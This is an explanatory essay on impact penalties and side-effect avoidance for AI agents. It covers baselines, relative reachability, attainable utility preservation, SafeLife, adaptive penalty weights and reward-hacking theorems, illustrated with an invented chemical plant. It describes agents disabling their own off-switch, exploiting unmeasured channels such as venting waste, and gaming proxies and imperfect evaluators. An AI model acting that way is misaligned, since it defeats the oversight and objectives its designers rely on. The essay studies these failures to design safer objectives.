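The designer chooses the type of baseline, and how much the agent can influence the baseline depends on that type. A starting state is fixed before the agent acts, much as the American sulphur scheme based its allowances on fuel that power stations had already burned. An inaction baseline is what would have happened without the agent. The agent cannot change that, but it may be the one predicting it. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their approach. The agent calculates the penalty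 with its own probability estimates, so if it changed how it makes those estimates, it might also change the penalty.

The stepwise baseline changes with every action the agent takes, like a crediting scheme that sets each year's baseline at the previous year's emissions. In the red-light example, once the car accelerates, hitting the pedestrian becomes the baseline outcome. Rollouts penalize the agent for this in advance, whereas the HFC-23 operators profited from a high baseline. But that penalty gives the agent no reason to brake once it has accelerated.

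The two also share a weakness in their use of averages. Regulators estimate a typical factory's emissions because they can't observe what would have happened at a particular one. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues discusses a person who walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. An agent that compared itself with the average could stop the person every time, break the vase itself 10% of the time, and still match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare each case with what would have happened on that occasion. A simulation can do this by replaying the same random events, but they don't see how anyone could do it in the real world. Lindner and colleagues recommend averaging over outside disturbances for a different reason. In a chaotic environment, any two particular histories soon diverge, so an agent compared with a single history would be penalized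 heavily for nearly everything it did.

The parallel fails in several ways, most importantly because the incentives are opposite. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that a side-effects baseline is a reference for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, rather than a standard for judging performance. In crediting, the distance from the baseline is the performance, and the operator wants it to be as large as possible. A dishonest operator would therefore exaggerate how much the factory would have polluted without the scheme. An agent with an impact penalty is penalised for that distance, so it would gain by making its plans look like what would have happened anyway.

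The operator also has private information and can profit from misleading the regulator. An agent in a gridworld has neither, since the researchers supply a perfect model. An AI that had to predict the real world with its own model would be somewhat closer to the operator's position, though the penalty would be part of its objective rather than a rule imposed by an outsider. Finally, a bad impact baseline doesn't give anyone a permit to do harm, whereas a bad credit lets its buyer emit more elsewhere.

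Chen's tolls are more like crediting because they involve contracts and money. Two of the rules would have helped with HFC-23. The contract fixes the safe default in advance, so the operator can't choose a convenient one after seeing the toll. The scheme also charges for added risk but never pays for reduced risk, so nobody can profit by creating a danger and then removing it.

Operators might still try to split one risky action into many small ones. Chen prevents this by basing the toll on the total exposure in an account. If the total toll is the square of the amount paid out, a single payment of 10 incurs a toll of 100. Ten successive payments of 1 incur tolls of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also total 100. The rule doesn't stop an operator from spreading payments over several accounts or companies, so the contract has to deal with that separately. The paper proves these results and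 leaves strategic behaviour by operators to later work.

### The baseline as a frame

Callon's frame determines which effects enter a calculation, and a baseline partly does the same because it determines which effects count as the agent's. At the hypothetical plant, two reasonable ways to imagine the world without the AI lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose the deviation is the absolute difference between the actual waste in the river and the baseline amount, and λ is 2. If "without the AI" means that the plant stands idle, the baseline is 0 units. The penalty then equals the river charge of 2 per unit, and the agent picks the careful plan as before. But if human managers were using the fast plan before the AI arrived and would have continued without it, the baseline is 5 units. The fast plan then scores 10 with no penalty, while the careful plan is 4 units away from the baseline and scores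 6 − 8 = −2. The agent therefore keeps polluting, and it would be penalized for reducing the waste that harms the fishermen.

The never-switched-on baseline gives the worse answer here, although it gave the better one on the motorway. The formula doesn't determine which baseline to use. We prefer the idle plant as the baseline because we already think the fishermen have a claim to a clean river, but the penalty was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

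A designer who measures harm instead of change must still choose a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that prominent definitions of harm compare a decision with what would have happened under a different one, and its own measure requires a default decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either specifies or takes from an existing policy. Whether surgery counts as harming a patient, for example, may depend on whether it is compared with a milder treatment or with no treatment.

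A baseline doesn't have to be perfect to prevent a lot of harm, and the plant example supports this. Suppose the designer chooses the idle plant as the baseline but wrongly predicts that the river would contain some waste even with the plant idle. With λ at 2, the agent still picks the careful plan as long as the predicted amount is below 2 units, twice what that plan discharges. At 3 units, it goes back to the fast plan. The designer can therefore use a rough estimate, provided that the agent cannot push it past 2 units.

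## Choosing which changes to penalise, and how heavily

After choosing the idle plant as the baseline, the designer of the invented plant must still choose the penalty formula's *deviation measure*, which quantifies how far the actual state is from the baseline, and its scale λ.

### Counting what has changed

The simplest measure lists some features of the world and adds up how far each one has moved:

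deviation = Σ |actual value of a feature − its baseline value|

The Σ means "add up over all the features", and the vertical bars mean that a rise counts the same as a fall. At the plant, the features might be the units of waste in the river and in the landfill.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a much longer list for an AI that might be powerful enough to take over the world. They would describe the world with millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. An AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of these variables, so they can help detect a takeover even if nobody cares about the variables themselves.

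The result depends heavily on which changes are listed. Naiff and Goel cite the objection that if impact meant the amount of mass displaced, killing every human being would count as a trivial impact. Adding up changes also ignores whether anyone can reverse them. A robot moves a box the same distance whether it slides it one square along a wall or one square into a corner, but the box gets stuck in the corner.

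### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues therefore measured what an agent's actions make impossible. They defined the *reachability* of a state as a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the agent can never reach that state. The designer can apply a discount, so that the number falls with every step the agent needs to get there.

A crude measure would ask only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that had broken one vase would lose nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* instead considers every possible state and averages the losses:

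deviation = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the actual state, 0)

The "max" means that only losses count. A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has 8 possible states if we ignore everything else in it. An agent that starts with all the vases intact can reach all 8. Breaking one vase leaves 4 states within reach, so the deviation is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only 1, so the deviation is 7/8 = 0.875. The crude measure gives 1 in both cases.

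Relative reachability is still not very sensitive to the size of the damage. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them, so the other ninety-nine together add slightly less than the first.

In Krakovna and colleagues' third test room, the agent cannot restore the original state whichever way it pushes the box, because the agent ends up on the other side of it. The crude penalty was therefore at its maximum for both routes and gave the agent no reason to keep the box out of the corner. Relative reachability was still sensitive enough to do so, because a box in the corner rules out many more states.

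### Counting what the agent could still achieve

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses *auxiliary rewards*, extra reward functions that the agent does not try to earn. For each one, the agent estimates the total it could collect if it took a particular action now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. This total is the action's *Q-value*. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing:

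penalty = Σ |Q-value of the action − Q-value of doing nothing|

AUP reward = specified reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is normally the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so the penalty is a share of what the agent could already achieve.

In a small example, a robot stands next to a vase, with an exit just beyond it. The robot can walk through the vase and reach the exit in one step, or go round it in two. It earns 1 point for arriving, and a point loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay. One auxiliary reward gives 1 point for each step on which the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 point for each step the robot spends at the exit. A point on every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

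| First action | Q-value, vase reward | Q-value, exit reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Start to go round | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Doing nothing delays the robot's arrival by a step, so the exit reward is then worth 9 instead of 10. The scale is 10 + 9 = 19. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, walking through the vase earns 1 − 0.67 × 11/19 = 0.61. The detour has no penalty on its first step. On its second, arriving instead of standing still raises the exit reward from 9 to 10, which incurs a penalty of 1. The detour therefore earns 0.9 × (1 − 0.67 × 1/19) = 0.87, and the robot goes round. Without the penalty, walking through the vase would earn 1 and the detour 0.9, so the robot would break the vase.

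This works because one of the auxiliary rewards is about the vase. If the robot had only the exit reward, both routes would have the same penalty and it would take the short one.

Turner and colleagues found in their 2019 paper that, surprisingly, they didn't have to choose the auxiliary rewards so carefully. They gave every state a random number between 0 and 1 and used those numbers as a reward. To see why this might work, suppose half of all possible states contain an intact vase. A random reward then has an even chance of being highest in one of those states, which the agent could no longer reach after breaking the vase. With five random rewards, the chance that none is highest in such a state is only 1 in 32. Five random rewards were enough in the room with the box.

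### From small rooms to a large game

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to do a simple task without causing a particular side effect: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. It earned 1 point for the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its final score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

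With 30 random auxiliary rewards and a perfect model of the next nine steps, AUP got the best outcome in all five rooms. An agent with no penalty caused the side effect in the rooms with the box, the person and the off-switch. Relative reachability failed in the room with the off-switch and, because of its baseline, in the one with the vase. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed only in the room with the off-switch.

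The off-switch explains why AUP counts gains as well as losses. If the agent does nothing in that room, it will soon be off and unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise it. When Turner and colleagues changed AUP to count only losses, the agent disabled the switch too. However, counting gains also penalises the agent for improvements that people would welcome.

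The perfect score is weaker evidence for auxiliary rewards than it looks, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and counted gains. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less calculation. Relative reachability requires a figure for every pair of states, or a million figures in a world of 1,000 states, whereas AUP learns Q-values only for its chosen rewards.

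The next test was SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that keep changing. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching, because no cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent. The reward depends only on certain cells, such as grey ones in marked places, and the side effect is damage to green cells, which don't affect the reward.

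Six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in the game SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, so giving each one a random number was no longer practical. Instead, the agent took random actions for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent about a million steps learning to earn that reward, and most of the remaining 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty.

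| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

The researchers also tried a simple feature penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start of the game. In the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts, the agent trained with this penalty protected the green cells better than the AUP agent did but earned less reward. In the fourth, it wandered and usually earned no reward. This is good evidence that measuring attainable goals works better than counting changes when the world changes by itself.

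More auxiliary rewards had made the agent safer in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one reward worked well while four or eight did worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspected that the penalty also happened to help the agent learn its task, which could explain why it sometimes earned more reward than an agent with no penalty. In the main comparison, the agents faced the same levels they had trained on, but AUP still caused fewer side effects than the agent with no penalty when every episode used a new level.

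Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the SafeLife work in a larger study of AI systems that seek power. More recently, researchers have applied the idea of protecting options to language-model agents, usually with less mathematics. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces reversibility checks on such agents back to side-effect penalties, and mentions POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

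*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for its five *reversibility classes*. These run from R0, for tool calls that only read information, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. By default, the software asks a person before any call in class R2 or above. Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to 536 tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels. Some of the disagreement was about whether it matters that an outsider may have seen a change before someone reversed it.

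### How heavy a penalty?

Suppose the plant's agent loses λ points for each unit of waste, whether the waste goes into the river or the landfill.

| Plan | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Careful | 6 − λ | 5.5 | **4** | −1 |
| Fast | 10 − 5λ | **7.5** | 0 | −25 |
| Landfill | 9 − 4λ | 7 | 1 | −19 |

When the penalty weight is below 1, the agent picks the fast plan. Between 1 and 6 it picks the careful plan, and above 6 it shuts the plant. It never prefers landfill, because burying waste is penalised as much as discharging it. The penalty succeeds where the river charge failed only because the designer thought to measure waste in both the landfill and the river.

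A good λ also lets the agent have the effects its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so the deviation measure alone can't distinguish the two. The designer needs to set λ low enough that the agent will still break eggs to make the omelette, but high enough that it won't break the vase to save a few steps.

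In the plant, any λ between 1 and 6 makes the agent choose the careful plan, but the useful range is often much narrower. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does what they want. Suppose the careful plan discharged 2.6 units of waste instead of 1. It would still be the best plan for society, but the agent would choose it only if λ was between about 2.14 and 2.31. A designer who lowered λ in steps of 0.5 would find the plant idle at 2.5 and burying waste at 2, and might never discover that a value in between would produce the careful plan.

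The scale in AUP makes λ easier to interpret. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, and reaching the goal was worth exactly 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

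In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks an agent's aims instead of tuning a single trade-off. The agent should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task, in that order. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure higher on the list. The low-impact term adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in, by comparing average auxiliary rewards over the states the agent thinks possible. Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, an agent that follows this ranking perfectly keeps the impact penalty at zero. At the invented plant, where every productive plan creates some waste, an agent that ranked avoiding waste above output would idle.

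### When every action changes everything

In a chaotic environment, even a trivial action can have enormous effects, as when someone's choice of breakfast changes the result of an election. A detailed deviation measure will then count every action as having a large impact, and Lindner and colleagues warn that this can stop the agent from acting at all.

Suppose running the plant alters the weather, and the measure counts this as 100 extra units for every plan except idling. The fast plan now scores 10 − 105λ, the landfill plan 9 − 104λ and the careful plan 6 − 101λ. The careful plan still needs a λ above 1 to beat the fast plan, but once λ exceeds about 0.095, all three score less than idling, which scores 0. The agent therefore picks the fast plan below that value and idles above it, and never picks the careful plan.

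Better predictions make the problem worse. An agent that can't forecast the weather will assign almost the same probability to a storm next month whether it acts or not, so Armstrong and Levinstein's measure gives it a small penalty. An agent with a powerful model of the atmosphere could foresee every storm it shifts and be penalised for each one. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's predictions, because it also needs them to avoid real harm.

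Using coarser features helps to some extent. For example, the measure could include a region's average rainfall but not the position of each cloud. But chaotic effects can show up in coarse features too, and an advanced AI might change how it represents the world to predict it better, which would leave the designer with no control over the level of detail.

AUP is less exposed to this because it barely penalises changes that leave the agent able to do what it could do before. In SafeLife, the agent could move crates with little penalty, since it could always put them back. But some chaotic effects do alter what an agent can achieve. Lindner and colleagues observe that it usually doesn't matter if an agent changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the result was a hurricane. The same physics produces both outcomes, so we need a measure that distinguishes them by how bad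 they are.

### Can a penalty do without human values?

Turner and colleagues reported in 2019 that their agents avoided side effects "*without* specification of what counts as a side effect". If this held generally, designers could protect everything people care about without having to say what it is.

Lindner and colleagues argue that it can't hold generally, and their example is also a chemical plant. An AI can choose among several reactions, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste they release. Some of the waste is toxic and some is harmless, such as oxygen. The AI will prefer to release a small amount of poison rather than a large amount of oxygen.

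Changing λ doesn't help if the measure counts all waste equally. Suppose the invented plant had a fifth plan, which makes 9 tonnes and releases 6 units of pure oxygen. Its true value is 9, more than twice that of the careful plan. But it scores 9 − 6λ, which is always less than the fast plan's 10 − 5λ, so the agent never picks it. Carbon markets avoid this mistake by giving each gas its own weight.

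A defender of AUP could reply that it measures options rather than mass. Releasing oxygen rules out no options, while poisoning a river may rule out many. Measuring options gets many cases right, because the things people value are often hard to replace, but it handles temporary harm badly. If the river washes itself clean in a few days, every state of the river is still reachable, so relative reachability without a discount gives a penalty of zero, even though the fishermen have lost several days' catch. The designer could add the fishermen's income to the description of the state, but that means deciding that their income matters.

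Saved copies create a similar problem for software agents. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a person then added something to it. Restoring the saved copy brought back exactly what the agent had started with. Measured by distance from the starting state, this is a perfect recovery, even though it erased the person's work.

Random auxiliary rewards are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on which details the designer includes in the state. A state in the gridworlds consisted of little more than the positions of the agent and a few objects or people, so a random reward nearly always depended on something that mattered. In a real factory, most differences between states concern details the gridworlds left out, such as dust and air currents, and most random rewards would too.

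The researchers who proposed these measures seem to accept much of this. Armstrong and Levinstein considered a penalty based on a large set of utility functions, chosen to include everything people may care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more heavily than others and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues imagined training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using those tasks as auxiliary rewards in a more ambitious job. Lindner and colleagues agree that value functions like these could separate good changes from bad ones, but warn that designers can get them wrong, just as they can the original reward.

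A weaker version of the claim still holds. Designers need to say roughly what matters, but they don't have to foresee every way of damaging it. If they think to include an auxiliary reward for clean water, it would discourage the plant's agent from causing spills that nobody had imagined, which could save them a great deal of work.

### Evaluators and an adjustable λ

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the attempt at neutrality. They keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks:

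penalty = Σ |evaluator's score for the action − its score for the baseline action|

The agent picks the action that maximises usefulness minus λ times this penalty. The evaluators don't have to agree about what the agent should do, because any difference between an evaluator's scores for the proposed action and the baseline action adds to the penalty.

The method also sets λ automatically. The user chooses a target α (alpha) for the average loss, where the loss measures how bad an outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1. After each action, the agent updates λ:

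new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The step size η (eta) controls how fast λ moves. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss. Let L be the value of λ from which the penalty always outweighs any gain in usefulness, so that the agent always takes the baseline action. After *n* actions,

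average loss ≤ α + ((L − starting λ) / η + 1) / *n*

Every loss above the target pushes λ up, but λ can't rise more than one step past L, because above L the agent takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss. The total excess is therefore limited, so the average excess per action shrinks as *n* grows. If L is 0.9, λ starts at 0 and the other settings are as above, the limit on the average loss is 20% after 100 actions and 11% after 1,000.

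The proof doesn't require the world to be stable or friendly, but it does require a finite number of states and actions. A baseline action with zero loss must always be available, so doing nothing can't be the baseline on a motorway. The evaluators must give every other action at least some penalty, and λ must not start too high. The agent must also learn the exact loss after each action, though Overman and Bayati show that bounded delays in reporting losses make little difference in the long run.

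The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by deceiving, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each option was for winning. Five evaluators, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. This loss can exceed 1, although the theorem assumes that it doesn't. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

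| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets, and the small overshoots are well within the theorem's bound for so few steps. The amount of reward lost varied a lot between games. The agent lost no reward with a 15% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it lost about a quarter with a 10% target in *Pendragon Rising*.

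Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts λ, with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. The adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62) at nearly the same violation rate (22.9% against 22.5%). In a pair of 70-step examples, it did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total harm was slightly higher. The method controlled the loss, which recorded whether a step harmed any animals but not how many.

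The guarantee therefore covers only observed losses. In the MACHIAVELLI experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, in separate calls. If it missed half of them, an observed rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 20%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the observed loss matter less and less over time if they average to zero, but a consistent error can raise the true rate permanently. They also say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average.

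Suppose the evaluator at the invented plant is a perfect waste meter, and the loss is 1 on days when the fishermen complain and 0 on other days. The target is 10%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 2, so the agent begins with the careful plan. The fishermen don't know where the waste comes from, so nobody complains, and λ falls by 0.01 a day. After 100 days λ reaches 1 and the agent switches to the fast plan, even though the meter has recorded every unit of waste. The basic update rule sets no lower limit on λ, so after another 100 days λ would become negative and the agent would start to earn points for polluting.

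## Whether any objective can be sealed

With λ set at 2, the agent at the hypothetical plant loses 2 points for each unit of waste it puts in the river or the landfill, so it picks the careful plan, which is the best of the four. Then the engineers find a way to turn the waste into gas and release it through a chimney, where nothing at the plant measures it. This *vent* plan makes 9.5 tonnes and puts 5 units of waste into the air, and each unit does 4 points of harm to the people downwind.

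| Plan | Score | Score at λ = 2 | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 − λ | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 − 5λ | 0 | 0 |
| Landfill | 9 − 4λ | 1 | −3 |
| Vent | 9.5 | **9.5** | −10.5 |

The vent plan scores highest for every λ above 0.1. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the scores of the other productive plans and leaves the vent plan's score at 9.5. The true value of the agent's choice falls from 4 to −10.5, while the instruments show more output and no waste.

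Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve, so it might penalise venting the gas even if the designer never thought of air pollution. Suppose the designer adds AUP to the existing penalty, and the careful plan incurs none of the new penalty. For the careful plan to score higher, AUP must take more than 5.5 points from the vent plan. This requires that the agent predict where the gas will go, and that at least one auxiliary reward depend on something the gas changes for a long time. A reward for keeping the plant fully staffed could be enough if the fumes made workers ill for months. But if the wind clears the fumes overnight and only strangers breathe them, the agent can still achieve everything it could before, so AUP misses harm worth 20.

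### Three strengths of seal

Objectives could differ in how well they are sealed against uncounted effects. An objective has a *complete seal* if pursuing it causes no uncounted effects. It has a *harm seal* if none of its uncounted effects is harmful, which is enough for it to count as sealed. It has a *bounded seal* if the uncounted harm stays below a stated limit.

Before the engineers thought of the vent, the agent always chose the careful plan. If the plant's pumps hum, the objective lacks a complete seal, because the reward doesn't depend on noise. If the noise bothers nobody, the objective can still have a harm seal. If the noise does the neighbours 0.3 of harm, the objective has only a bounded seal, with a limit of, say, 1. The vent also breaks the bounded seal.

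A limit like this holds only for a given range of actions. The engineers could truthfully have promised that uncounted harm would stay below 1 as long as the agent had only the first four plans. That promise is still true after they discover the vent, but it no longer applies to their plant.

### A general argument against seals

The following argument combines Callon's claim about outside connections with Amodei and colleagues' claim about what objectives omit, although neither source makes it:

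1. An objective ranks outcomes by a limited description of them.
2. An agent that acts has to use things that have connections to matters outside that description.
3. Some of those matters count.
4. Any term that a designer adds to the objective is another limited description.

Therefore no objective is sealed.

The vent example fits every step of the argument. The reward covered tonnes and two kinds of waste, the plant had a chimney, people downwind had to breathe the air there, and a charge on fumes would still not cover whatever the engineers thought of next. But each premise has exceptions or needs a qualification.

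Chess is the clearest exception. A chess program ranks outcomes only as a win, draw or loss, but its moves affect nothing else that anyone needs to protect. The program has no complete seal, since its computer uses electricity and warms the room, but it seems to have a harm seal, or something very close to one. This depends on the program only being able to choose legal moves. If it could also edit the computer's files, it might win by changing the position on the board, and its objective would not penalize damage to the other files.

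The third premise is about particular cases, so pointing out that everything is connected doesn't establish it. A plant that warms a river by a thousandth of a degree has an uncounted effect, but probably nobody is worse off. Small harms can add up, though. If one plant's software causes an uncounted loss of 0.01 a day, 10,000 plants running the same software cause a loss of 100 a day. Limiting the loss from each plant therefore doesn't limit the total.

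The fourth premise is true, but a limited description can protect things it doesn't mention. In the SafeLife experiments, for example, the auxiliary reward reduced the damage to green cells although nobody had designed it to protect them. The agents still destroyed some green cells, so the result supports the hope for a bounded seal more than for a harm seal.

Repairs can also leave smaller and smaller gaps. If every repair removed half of the remaining uncounted harm, ten repairs would reduce 20 units of harm to about 0.02. The objective would still be incomplete, but few people would care. In the plant example, uncounted harm grew with each repair. With no charges, the agent chose the fast plan and caused 10 units of uncounted harm. After the river charge it chose landfill and caused 12, and after the charge on buried waste it chose the vent and caused 20. These numbers are invented, and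 the argument doesn't determine which pattern is more common.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives, reports that most experienced developers and researchers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. It recommends continuing to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. A test can reveal the loopholes that one agent has found, but a more capable agent, or one with more options, may find others.

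The general argument therefore rules out a complete seal for any agent that acts in the physical world. It rules out a harm seal only when the agent can affect something that matters and its objective gives it no reason to leave that thing alone. It doesn't rule out a bounded seal, because none of its premises concerns the size of the harm.

### How much harm an omission can do

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to study the size of the harm. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as output or clean air, and assume that people always want more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited stock of resources, so once the stock is fully in use, a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot maximises a *proxy*, a reward function that stands in for what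 people want but depends on only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if a robot improves its proxy as far as possible and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished improving the proxy.

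One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The table below follows these rules, with invented starting values and a floor of 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
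|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does some good, because it starts with too little revenue and engagement. Then the true value falls below its starting level. The proxy rises the whole time, so a designer who watched only the proxy wouldn't know when to stop.

A fall from 16 to 14.1 is small, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad. One of the omitted attributes must be able to fall low enough, and the trade-offs must eventually turn bad whichever attributes the robot favours. Formally, the second condition is that, for any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world in which changing things too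 much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

Diminishing returns are one reason this condition might hold, since extra revenue matters less to people who already have plenty. The condition fails if the robot can always exchange one unit of an omitted attribute for an equally valuable unit of a listed one. It could then keep exchanging them forever without making anyone worse off overall.

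This is the most serious challenge to a bounded seal, because it applies to every proxy that leaves something out, however well the designer chose the rest. But the size of the harm depends on the floors, the lowest levels the omitted attributes can reach. If the worst the plant could do to the air cost people 50 in total, the harm would be limited, though perhaps still serious. The theorem also assumes that every omitted attribute competes with the listed ones for resources. A robot gains nothing by lowering an attribute that uses no resources it wants, so a designer may be able to leave such attributes out safely.

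Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the robot's score is then a real gain for people. Impact penalties aim for this lack of side effects, but the authors expect it to remain hard in practice because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower its true reward.

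Leaving something out doesn't always make a proxy hackable. In one paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

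This safety depends on which policies the robot can choose. Ignoring the vent for now, suppose the designer of the hypothetical plant gives up on measuring waste and awards 1 point for the careful plan and 0 for any other.

| Policy | Proxy | True net value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 4 |
| Idle or fast | 0 | 0 |
| Landfill | 0 | −3 |
| Careful half the time, landfill half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
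| Careful 40% of the time, idle 60% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The proxy never reverses the order of two single plans. But once the agent can choose at random between plans, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the mixture with landfill above the mixture with idling even though the mixture with idling has the higher true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a proxy can nearly always be hacked. The theorem applies to any set of policies in which the agent can vary its action probabilities a little in every direction. On such a set, a proxy that values some policies above others is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the true reward gives them all the same value.

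Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different reward levels are parallel. If the proxy's surfaces are not parallel to the true reward's, there is a direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. An agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can move in that direction.

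A second theorem is more encouraging. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, there is usually a useful unhackable proxy that makes different distinctions from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result: the points that represent the policies must not all lie on one straight line. Two points always do, which explains why the theorem can fail when an agent has only two policies. If one policy is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes between them ranks them either correctly or in reverse. The same paper extends the theory to errors in an agent's model of the world and finds a similar impossibility, but no comparable guarantee for finite sets.

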